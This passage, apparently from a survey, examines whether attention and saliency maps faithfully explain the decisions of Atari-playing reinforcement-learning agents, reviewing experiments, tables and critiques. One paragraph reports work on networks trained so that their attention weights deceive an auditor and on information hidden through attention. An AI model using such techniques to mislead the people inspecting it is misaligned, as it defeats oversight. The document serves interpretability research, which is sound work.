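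The dark regions can still affect the action, because each location contributes its weight times its value. A region with a weight of 0.006 contributes as much as the bomb if its values are 148 times as large. In the agent by Mott and colleagues, the recurrent layer keeps the content values between −1 and 1, which limits how far one dark location can shift an answer, but later layers can amplify a small shift.

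Small weights can also add up. The 14 dark regions together hold 8% of the weight. On a grid of 540 locations, if one location had a weight of 0.73 and the others had 0.0005 each, the others would still supply 27% of the answer.

Finally, the weights themselves depend on the whole frame. If a second bomb appears in a dark region and scores 7, that region's weight jumps from 0.006 to 0.87, and the weight of region 10 falls to 0.12. A small weight therefore means that the region's present content contributes little, not that the policy would ignore a change there. (A hard selector that reads the whole frame has the same property, but its action module doesn't.)

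The average can also mix information from distant places. If a value held only the column number, two equally weighted bombs in columns 1 and 3 would give the same average as one bomb in column 2. The 64 position numbers make an exact match like this unlikely, and Mott and colleagues point out that the network can keep items apart by storing them in different parts of the value. But the map shows only two bright spots, so a reader can't tell from it whether the later layers can still separate the items.

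Mott and colleagues tested how much the small weights matter. In a trained agent, they set every weight below a tenth of its map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest, and had the agent play each game 15 times.

| Game | Score after the cutoff, relative to the unmodified agent |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

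They conclude that the agent mostly uses the areas of high attention. The results support this, although the uncertainties are wide enough to allow a drop in score of about a fifth in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The test measures the score over whole games, so it can't rule out that an area of low attention determined a particular action.

Even with the cutoff, the agent lacks the guarantee that cropping pixels provides. As in other convolutional networks, each location's features come from an area wider than its grid square. The recurrent layer spreads information further because it stores a separate memory at each location and mixes it with the neighbouring memories at every step. Information can therefore cross the whole grid in 26 steps, or less than two seconds of play, so a bright location may hold features of something that was elsewhere on the screen a second ago.

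### Scores on 57 games

Soft attention did not reduce the overall score. Mott and colleagues trained one agent per game and compared it with two agents without attention. On their scale, random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, no memory | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| No attention, with memory | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |
| Soft attention | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |

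The attention agent scored higher than the agent without memory on 26 games and lower on 26, with five ties. In Berzerk it reached 1,844% to the other agent's 40%, while in Chopper Command it reached 12% to the other's 5,885%. The results show that soft attention can be competitive, but not that it helps in general.

A second experiment measured how much the agent gains from taking its queries from memory, by comparing it with two variants. One used learned queries that stayed the same on every frame. The other had no queries and weighted each location by the size of its key. The original agent and both variants trained for two billion steps on seven games.

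| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 904% | 226% | 548% |
| Asteroids | 541% | 88% | 126% |
| Berzerk | 1,154% | 285% | 334% |
| Enduro | 275% | 275% | 275% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414% | 198% | 200% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 1,436% | 49% |
| Space Invaders | 3,513% | 1,798% | 2,395% |

Mott and colleagues write that performance dropped significantly on six of the seven games, but the scores they report fell on only five, since Enduro stayed level. They say Seaquest was the exception because its enemies arrive in a fixed pattern, which leaves little need for sequential decisions. That may be part of the reason, but the agent with queries from memory scored 547% on Seaquest in the 57-game comparison, so results for this game seem to vary a lot between training runs.

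On the five games where the memory made a difference, the same frame can produce different maps depending on what happened earlier. An observer can't reconstruct the query from the frame and the map alone.

### A fish, a maze and a trip wire

Mott and colleagues tested whether the objects under the bright areas influenced the action or merely coincided with it. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots at fish and other enemies, they drew an extra fish into the frames the agent received. It entered from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so it did not disappear when shot, and the submarine turned back and fired again.

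This is stronger evidence than a map alone. The added pixels were the only difference from the ordinary game, so they must have caused both the change in the map and the shots. But Mott and colleagues describe only one sequence and don't report how often the agent reacted this way.

Other patterns come from watching the maps during play. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, both set in mazes, the bright area ran along possible paths ahead of the player. When the bright area reached a ghost, the agent produced or followed a different path. Mott and colleagues interpret this as planning, but it also fits a simpler rule in which the agent checks nearby corridors for ghosts and turns away from any it finds.

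They call a third pattern a "trip wire". In Space Invaders, two bright spots stay on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crosses one of them, the ship immediately moves the other way. In Breakout, attention first spreads around the ball. Once the ball passes a certain point, attention narrows to a spot on its path, and the paddle moves when the ball gets there.

A trip wire is hard to interpret because the bright area is usually empty. The policy may be using the information that no bullet is there, which would help explain why the ship stays where it is. An observer may instead take the bright area for noise, or for the place where the ship is about to go. Erasing objects wouldn't reveal the trip wire, since there is nothing to erase, and blurring an empty patch barely changes it. The direct test is to draw a bullet into the spot, as with the fish, and check whether the ship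 moves.

Mott and colleagues similarly argue that methods that perturb the image can't reveal decisions based on something absent from the frame. A hard selector could also produce a trip wire by placing a box around empty space. But with only one region, it would have to ignore the rest of the screen while it waited for the bullet, whereas the soft agent can use just one of its four maps as the trip wire.

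### "What" and "where"

Each query has 8 numbers that it multiplies with the content part of the key and 64 that it multiplies with the spatial basis. The score of a location is therefore a sum of two parts, and the softmax turns the sum into a product:

$$\alpha_l \propto \exp(\text{what}_l) \times \exp(\text{where}_l).$$

Mott and colleagues coloured the map red where the content ("what") part of a location's score dominated and blue where the position ("where") part did. The colour reached full strength when one part exceeded the other by $\log 10$, which makes its factor ten times as large.

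In the racing game Enduro, each of the three maps shown had a different mixture of "what" and "where". One scanned the horizon with a mixed query, then changed to mostly "what" when it began to follow an approaching car. Another was mostly "where" and stayed on the road just ahead of the player, like a trip wire. The third was mostly "what" and followed the player's car and the score. This colouring helps with the empty-spot problem, because a blue spot on empty road suggests that the policy is monitoring a place rather than misidentifying an object.

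Some of what a map highlights, such as the score display, may have little to do with the action. The same network also estimates the return, and Mott and colleagues think the score is important for that estimate. They found that one map in Ms. Pac-Man mainly affected the action and another mainly affected the estimate. An observer who assumes that every bright area explains the current move would misread the second map. Mott and colleagues warn that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

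### Between soft and hard

Several designs make soft maps look more like a choice of region. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) added a weighting module to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent. The resulting agent, region-sensitive Rainbow, computes two 7-by-7 maps, multiplies the image features by each, and adds the results. It doesn't average over locations, so later layers still receive the features in their original places and need no spatial basis.

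They display a "gaze", a sharp cutout of the screen. To draw it, they take the highest score on a map, calculate how strongly each pixel affects that score, and keep only the pixels with a strong effect. The cutout looks like a hard crop, but the network still uses all 49 locations. The cutout shows which pixels produced the highest score, and these may differ from the pixels that affected the action.

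The gazes nevertheless suggested surprising strategies. In Enduro, the player has to pass a set number of cars each day and earns nothing for passing more. With 13 cars left to pass, one gaze moved from the road to the counter, but the driving did not noticeably change. After the agent reached the target, both gazes rested on the flags that mark completion, and it stopped driving. Shortly before the next day, one gaze moved to the mountains and the sky, whose colours signal dawn, and the agent started driving again. Yang and colleagues conclude that the flags and the dawn caused these changes. They did not test this by editing either out of the image, and the shift to the counter shows that a gaze can move without visibly affecting the action.

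Region-sensitive Rainbow scored higher than its developers' reimplementation of Rainbow on seven of eight games and tied on Pong. The benefit seems to depend on the training method. When Nikulin and colleagues trained the same module with PPO, it scored below the standard network on five of six games. In BeamRider, it scored 583 points, compared with 6,949 for the standard network.

A 2019 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people working on AI safety, changed the training objective instead. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues rebuilt the agent of Yang and colleagues with PPO and added a penalty for diffuse maps. The penalty is the entropy of the weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

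$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_{l} \alpha_l \log \alpha_l.$$

Entropy is highest when all weights are equal and zero when one location has all the weight. On a 7-by-7 map, its maximum is $\log 49 = 3.89$. If one location has a weight of 0.9 and the other 48 share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.71. Two locations with 0.5 each give 0.69, so a low entropy doesn't imply a single focus, and it can occur even when every location has some weight.

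With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the maps developed a few clear peaks, and the agents earned reward as quickly as they did without the penalty. The researchers tested six games for 10 million frames each, but BeamRider was uninformative because none of the agents had learned to play it by then. The researchers expect a much stronger penalty to hurt performance because it would keep the agent from relating distant objects to each other. The penalty makes a map easier to read, but every weight stays above zero, so the map still doesn't guarantee that any region had no effect on the decision.

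Free-Lunch Saliency (FLS), the design by Nikulin and colleagues that shades whole receptive fields, gives every location a positive weight. It is sometimes grouped with sparse attention because one version is called Sparse FLS, but "sparse" refers to that version's convolutional layers. The weights come from the function $\log(1 + e^{s})$, where $s$ is a location's score, and they needn't add up to 1. If the module learned nothing and every score stayed at zero, every location would still have a weight of 0.69, so only differences in brightness are informative.

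Sparse FLS scored about the same as the standard network in BeamRider (6,634 against 6,949) and had higher average scores in the other five games, though the variation was large. Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. Their main measure is the map's average brightness at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean. Sparse FLS had the best match of five designs in Enduro, at 1.59, and the worst in Breakout, at 0.51. In Breakout, a simpler attention agent matched human gaze much better, at 1.34, yet its game score was about the same (601 against 624). A match with human gaze makes a map plausible, but it doesn't show that the map reflects what the agent's decisions depend on.

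Some newer methods produce weights of exactly zero. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning policies that sample a binary mask in each attention layer, with a penalty that controls how many connections stay open. A closed connection passes nothing on, as in hard attention. But each of the policy's several layers mixes locations, so an observer has to trace the open connections back through all of them to find which parts of the image could have contributed.

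Researchers disagree about whether sparser weights are easier to interpret. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found that as attention in text classifiers became sparser, it agreed less with the measured importance of the input words. They suggest that the network spreads the information about each word over other positions before the attention step. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a small network that learned to add two-digit numbers. With sparse attention, the network attended to the two digits it was adding and then to the carried digit only when there was one, while the ordinary version spread its attention widely. In a game, sparse weights are likely to help only if each location's features still mainly describe that location.

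### Soft and hard versions of one agent

The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network of Sorokin and colleagues provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of soft and hard attention. Its soft version takes a weighted average of the features at all 49 locations, while its hard version uses the weights as probabilities to draw one location. The table gives the best average score each agent reached during five million training steps.

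| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Tutankham | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attention or memory | 241 | 1,284 | 916 | 197 | 1,976 |
| DQN with memory | 72 | 1,421 | 571 | 181 | 3,512 |
| Hard attention | 20 | 3,005 | 558 | 128 | 2,510 |
| Soft attention | 11 | 7,263 | 650 | 197 | 5,356 |

Soft attention scored higher than hard attention on every game except Breakout, where both scored very poorly. The hard version also relied on soft attention during training. Its convolutional layers started from the trained soft version's weights, and part of its training used the soft average. Sorokin and colleagues also tried adding a term that rewards varied choices of location, but it did not improve results.

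The biggest gap was in Seaquest, where the submarine has to surface regularly for air. The hard agent never learned to do this. Sorokin and colleagues blame the policy-gradient method used to train its selector, because that method tends to settle on a strategy that no small change improves. This seems plausible, since surfacing is rewarded only much later and the selector has to learn from the outcome of single draws. In the soft agent's maps, the brightest area was on the oxygen gauge before the submarine rose, then moved to the submarine.

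The failure in Breakout probably has less to do with attention. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the memory was trained on sequences that were too short, but longer sequences did not bring the score up to DQN's. When Nikulin and colleagues removed the memory from the soft version and trained it with PPO for ten times as many steps, it scored 601 in Breakout and only 1,453 in Seaquest. The ranking of the two games reversed, so a comparison based on one training method is weak evidence of what an attention mechanism can do.

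### Is attention an explanation?

Language researchers have debated attention maps in more detail than games researchers have. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text, assign each word a weight and answer from the weighted average. They expected the weights in a faithful map to agree with other measures of importance, and a different map to produce a different output.

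The maps mostly failed both tests. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, and they often found very different ones. In one review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

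Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the network would not have produced these alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights for each text separately and left the rest of the network unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give the same verdicts with different maps. This worked on film reviews, but the maps could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had. They then used the weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word by itself. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

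They also tested whether the networks needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, setting all attention weights equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they argue that the map can't explain much in such a case. The same check makes sense for games. In the seven-game experiment, the source of the queries made no difference in Enduro, so the detailed strategies in its maps may matter less for the score than they appear to.

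The existence of alternative maps that give the same answer is a weak objection to spatial maps. In the agent by Mott and colleagues, keeping an answer fixed imposes 184 conditions on 540 weights, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 imposes one more. The weights can therefore change in at least 355 independent ways without changing the answer. This follows from the number of weights and conditions, whatever the agent has learned, so it can't be used to distinguish a faithful map from an unfaithful one.

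A more serious objection is that networks often mix their inputs before the attention step. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, 0.65 on the film reviews, in networks that process each word separately before that step. They think the other networks did worse because every position already contained information from the whole text. In games, convolutional layers and a recurrent layer that mixes neighbouring locations cause the same problem. Jain and Wallace mention hard attention as a possible improvement, but it would help only if it selected from the inputs themselves, not from features that already mix them.

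In two further results, attention maps mislead even though the network uses the weights. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020), Bai, Liang and colleagues found a soft-attention counterpart of encoding. They added four meaningless words to every film review, and one network put 68% of its weight on the first of them when the review was positive and 0.1% when it was negative. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trains networks so that the weights they actually use mislead an auditor. Normal game training would neither reward nor penalise this kind of deception.

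Recent evidence from models that answer questions about images suggests that an attention map can mark the regions a model needs without indicating whether its answer is correct. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports that hiding the image regions with the most attention lowered a model's accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. But *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found almost no correlation between the shape of the attention map and whether the answer was correct in three other models, and *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes models that attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Likewise, in the shooting game, a bright spot on the bomb could correctly mark a region the policy needs without indicating that the ship will dodge.

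*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the premise of the debate, arguing that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered for an output should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. For a policy, attention weights are still useful for finding out how information reached the action module, even where they measure each pixel's importance poorly.

The table compares the two kinds of attention in game-playing and robot policies.

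| | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | With the weights fixed, a location's features count in proportion to its weight, but no location drops out completely | With the region and the memory fixed, pixels outside the region can't change the action, provided the network crops before it computes features |
| Training | Ordinary gradients | REINFORCE, Q-learning, evolution or a soft stage first, with more risk of settling on a poor strategy |
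| Return | Competitive with full-view agents on 57 Atari games, and higher than hard attention on four of the five games that Sorokin and colleagues tested | Usually below full-view agents in games, but sometimes above them for robots that learn from few demonstrations |
| Ways to misread | Treating dark areas as unused, dismissing a trip wire as noise, or taking a map that serves the return estimate as the reason for an action | Assuming that the crop's content caused the action, or that an object without a box played no part |

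## How saliency maps computed after training compare

A saliency map measures how sensitive a policy's output is to each part of the image, whereas the box around a hard selector's choice marks what the action module received. Researchers can produce both for a hard-attention policy and use each to check the other.

### Small changes to single pixels

The simplest maps use the gradient. Suppose a network outputs $Q(x, a)$, its prediction of the return that follows action $a$ on frame $x$. Close to a particular frame $x_0$, this prediction changes almost linearly:

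$$Q(x, a) \approx Q(x_0, a) + w^{\top}(x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(x, a)}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The saliency of a pixel is the size of its entry in $w$. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) interpret the brightest pixels as those that need to change the least to affect the prediction. These maps are also called Jacobian maps, after the matrix of gradients of several outputs.

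The gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes to the image, and these changes may not correspond to anything in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that following the gradient tends to produce unrealistic images. In the shooting game, a bright pixel on the bomb might mean that a slightly greener bomb would raise the value of moving right, but it wouldn't show what the policy would do if there were no bomb.

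A gradient map can also be blank when an agent's action depends heavily on the image. The controller in AttentionAgent receives only the positions of the ten highest-ranked patches, and a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes which patches those are. The gradient of the action with respect to the pixels is therefore zero on almost every frame.

### Blurring one patch

Greydanus and colleagues make a larger change. To test location $(i, j)$, they mix the frame $I$ with a blurred copy of it, $B$:

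$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + B \odot M_{ij}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a round spot that is strongest at $(i, j)$ and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the ball in Pong is at that location, it blurs into a smudge, which makes its exact position harder to determine. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add its own edges and colour to the image.

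The saliency of the location is

$$\text{saliency}(i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left(u_a(I) - u_a(I')\right)^2,$$

where $u_a$ is the score that the network gives action $a$ before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction. They make a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the return.

Greydanus and colleagues used scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but a change in scores doesn't always change the action. Suppose the scores for left, right, fire and wait are 0, 2, −1 and −1. If blurring the score counter raises all four scores by 1, the probabilities stay the same, yet the counter's saliency is 2. If blurring a missile lowers the score for right alone, from 2 to 1, the probability of moving right falls from 0.81 to 0.61, but the missile's saliency is only 0.5.

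The method blurs only the current frame, so the map doesn't show the influence of information already in memory. In a separate test, the researchers shrank the memory's values by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The researchers caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

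The researchers also tested the maps in a case where they knew which cue the agents could use. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's most likely action, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. All the agents matched or exceeded human scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart from their play. The maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games. This is good evidence that blurring can reveal a strong shortcut in a known place, but most questions about a policy involve weaker cues.

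### Removing whole objects

Iyer and colleagues find objects by comparing the frame with stored pictures of them. They then paint over one object with the background colour, which gives a new frame $x_o$, and compute

$$w_o = Q(x, a) - Q(x_o, a).$$

A positive value marks a "good" object, which raises the predicted return, and a negative value marks a "bad" one, which lowers it. This effect differs from the object's effect on the choice of action, though the two are easy to confuse. The table gives invented predictions for the shooting game, with a second enemy added far from the ship.

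| Frame | Left | Right | Fire | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Without the bomb | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Without the distant enemy | 9 | 13 | 8 | 8 |

For "right", the bomb's saliency is 10 − 12 = −2 and the distant enemy's is 10 − 13 = −3. The enemy looks more important, but only removing the bomb changes the best action, from "right" to "fire". The predictions combine how good the situation is with how good each action is, so Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, recommend measuring the two separately.

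The table compares the questions that the maps and the box answer.

| Device | Question |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Which pixels would change the output most if they changed very slightly? |
| Blur map | How much does the output change when detail around this point is lost? |
| Object map | How much does the predicted return change when background replaces this object? |
| Box from a hard selector | Which pixels of this frame could the action module use? |

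A dark area on a saliency map means only that one kind of change had little effect. If two bombs threaten the ship, erasing just one may leave "right" as the best action, so both could look unimportant. By contrast, the guarantee for pixels outside a hard selector's box covers every kind of change to them.

### Testing the stories told about saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps, including attention maps, as evidence. They searched a pool of 90 papers and collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 of them. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support. For one of these, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the researchers added a pellet next to a familiar route, and the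 agent didn't collect it. The other 43 include claims about the trip wires described by Mott and colleagues and the Enduro gazes described by Yang and colleagues.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own agents, which had no memory. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could set the score and the positions of objects directly. This changes the state of the game, and the game then draws the frame from that state, whereas a blur changes only the frame.

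In Breakout, agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight the area around it. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels by moving the wall sideways and checking whether the highlighted area followed the tunnel. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. They conclude that the explanation doesn't hold for all possible tunnels. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them, since the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

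In the maze game Amidar, the player has to cover every path while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways and measured reward and saliency over 1,000 steps. The table shows the correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

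| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Same number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The agent played worse, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. The fall in reward suggests that the score does affect play, as the maps indicated. However, the score was about as salient when the agent played badly as when it played well, so its saliency couldn't show how the agent used it.

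The third explanation was that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed brighter. In the object maps, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak, and its sign differed between enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation stayed between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but the correlations ranged from −0.126 to 0.132 when the researchers moved the enemies. An observer could therefore see a real pattern in recorded play and wrongly conclude that distance causes it.

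Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses rather than as explanations. Their experiments cover only two games and one type of agent, but they show that a bright, sensible-looking map isn't enough evidence for an explanation by itself.

### Stating a claim so that it can fail

They also propose a standard form for claims based on a map:

*X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, resulting in B.*

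Here X is something on the screen, R is what the network has learned to represent, and B is behaviour over many frames. To make a claim in this form, a researcher must name a behaviour that an experiment could fail to find.

"The policy picked region 10 because it was watching the bomb" doesn't meet this standard, because "watching" has no clear consequences. A testable version would be "The chosen region contains the bomb, so the policy has learned to detect a bomb directly above the ship, and detecting one makes the ship leave that column." If a researcher moves the bomb and the ship together into another column, the policy should choose the region that now contains the bomb, and the ship should move out from under it. The claim fails if the policy still chooses region 10 or the ship stays put.

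For hard attention, R must also specify which part of the policy has learned to detect the bomb. If only the selector has, the policy may be encoding. A claim that the action module detects the bomb in its crop also implies that erasing the bomb, with the region held fixed, should make the ship less likely to dodge.

### Saliency over the course of training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine saliency maps with tests of behaviour. By "attention" they mean saliency, not attention weights. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average over a set of frames $X$:

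$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \sum_{p \in o} R_p(x).$$

$R_p(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$ on frame $x$, and $h(o)$ is the result for object $o$, such as the ball or the bricks. The researchers compute $h$ on the same frames repeatedly during training, so any change in $h$ must come from the network's weights. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides an output among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

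In one Breakout study, ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms. Early in training, saliency in all of them shifted from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks came to hold about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but about 20% in agents trained with PPO and A2C, which learn action probabilities directly. QR-DQN agents scored about the same as PPO and A2C agents, so this difference could not be seen from scores alone.

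The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some points in training, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in saliency between the algorithms also appeared with two gradient methods and with blurring, so it doesn't depend on one mapping method.

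A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The extra ball still had some saliency, and agents sometimes went after it in controlled trials. When the extra ball earned rewards, it had higher saliency than the original ball, and agents chose it more often.

These results answer part of the criticism by Atrey and colleagues, because each saliency pattern is paired with a behaviour that could have contradicted it. They support claims about groups of agents more than claims about single decisions. The totals also depend on the list of objects, so $h$ would miss a trip wire in empty space, which belongs to no object. Hard attention allows a similar record. Sahni and Isbell, for example, counted what their window covered during training.

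### Benchmarks and known answers

In 2021 Huber and colleagues published what they believe was the first computational comparison of how faithful saliency maps are for reinforcement-learning agents. They tested five methods that compute saliency by altering the input image, using DQN agents in four Atari games. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer back, which should considerably change any map that reflects what the network has learned. Maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended only weakly on the output layer. A likely reason is that the method adds up changes across all actions, and even a random output layer passes on the size of the changes in earlier layers. The maps may therefore show which pixels affect the network's output overall, regardless of which action they favour.

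In another test, Huber and colleagues started with a frame of black or random pixels and restored the original pixels 84 at a time, most salient first. If the saliency map is faithful, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The methods performed quite differently depending on whether they measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the action.

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually do the reverse, removing whatever an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. A fall is hard to interpret because the agent may have lost information it needed, or the altered image may be unlike any it saw in training.

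The benchmark in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by checking predictions drawn from them. It uses 41 scenarios and three policies trained with different goals in Crafter, an open-world game. A language model explains a policy's decision in words, using tools such as SHAP, which estimates each input's average contribution across many combinations of inputs. An evaluating model then uses the explanation to make five predictions about what the policy would do if the game's state were different, and the benchmark runs the policy to see whether they are right.

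Kim and colleagues score text explanations instead of saliency maps. When the system writing the explanations did not check its claims, predictions from them were correct 17% of the time, compared with 46% when it tested its claims on the policy before answering. Both versions wrote almost equally fluent text, so fluency indicates little about faithfulness.

None of these tests can be checked against a known answer about what the policy used. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe this as a general problem for explaining game-playing agents. They built a differentiable software version of the Atari 2600 console that reproduces 64 games exactly. Researchers can check an explanation of the console against its known workings, such as the path from the joystick to the screen, but the policy's network remains as hard to interpret as before.

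### Hard selection as a test of saliency methods

A model with hard selection supplies part of the missing answer, because its design withholds some inputs from the part that makes the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, used this to test explanation methods on a network that rates beers from written reviews. Its selector, $\text{sel}$, picks words from the review $x$, and its predictor, $\text{pred}$, rates the beer from those words alone. The test works as follows:

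1. Run the selector on the review to get the selected words, $\text{sel}(x)$.
2. Run the selector again on those words alone. Keep the review only if it selects all of them again.
3. Delete each selected word in turn. If the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at least 0.1, count the word as clearly relevant.
4. Ask the explanation method to rank all the words. It makes an error if it ranks an unselected word above a clearly relevant one.

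The second step guards against encoding, which the researchers call a handshake. If $\text{sel}(\text{sel}(x)) = \text{sel}(x)$, then

$$\text{pred}(\text{sel}(\text{sel}(x))) = \text{pred}(\text{sel}(x)),$$

so deleting all the unselected words together leaves the rating unchanged. This step removed 15.9% of the reviews for ratings of appearance, 72.0% for aroma and 39.2% for palate. These aren't rates of encoding, because a selection can also change for harmless reasons, such as dropping an unimportant "the".

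The table shows how often each method ranked an unselected word as the most important. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the review, and L2X is the method that classified digits from a single pixel.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.24% | 14.79% | 2.92% |
| SHAP | 4.74% | 4.24% | 2.65% |
| L2X | 6.58% | 12.95% | 12.77% |

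Less serious ranking errors were more common, affecting 9% to 32% of reviews. Some errors by LIME and SHAP may arise because both methods measure a word's average importance across altered copies of the review, not its importance in the original. The selector may pick other words in those copies, so a word can matter there without mattering in the original. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, treats both kinds of importance as legitimate, and also warns that inputs that cancel each other out can pass the check in the second step. In the shooting game, for example, two enemies might push the selector's choice in opposite directions. Erasing both would leave the box in place, but erasing one could move it.

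Camburu and colleagues suggested repeating the test on images by blurring the parts that a selector leaves out. A hard-attention policy that crops before computing features allows a stricter test. With the region and memory fixed, every pixel outside the box should have zero saliency for the action module. Exact gradients always meet this requirement, but the blur method doesn't, because its mask still has 61% of its full strength 5 pixels from the centre and 14% at 10 pixels. A blur centred just outside the box therefore alters pixels inside it, and the map may show a bright rim around the box that doesn't reflect what the policy used.

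### Saliency through the selector

Saliency can in turn supply what the box leaves out, which is why the selector chose that region. In the two-step form, a pixel $p$ can affect the probability of an action in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{l} \frac{\partial S(l)}{\partial x_p}\, A(a \mid c_l) \;+\; \sum_{l \text{ containing } p} S(l)\, \frac{\partial A(a \mid c_l)}{\partial x_p}.$$

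The formula leaves out the memory and the region's number for brevity. The first sum is the pixel's effect on the choice of region, and the second is its effect through the crops that contain it. An ordinary saliency map of the whole policy mixes the two, so separate maps for the selector and the action module are more informative.

In the shooting game, erasing the enemy in region 3 made "right" more likely, so a map of the whole policy could highlight the enemy. With region 10 fixed, a map of the action module would not highlight the enemy, but a map of the selector would. Together, the maps would show that the enemy affected the action by changing which region the selector chose.

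The same approach could reveal the enemy in the maze, which determines whether the agent flees, though no box is ever placed on it. A researcher would blur the enemy and measure how much the selector's region scores change. A large change would justify testing whether the selector responds to the enemy's distance. If the selector chooses before the frame arrives, as in the designs of Mnih and colleagues and Querido and colleagues, a selector map of the current frame is always blank, so the researcher would have to alter earlier frames instead.

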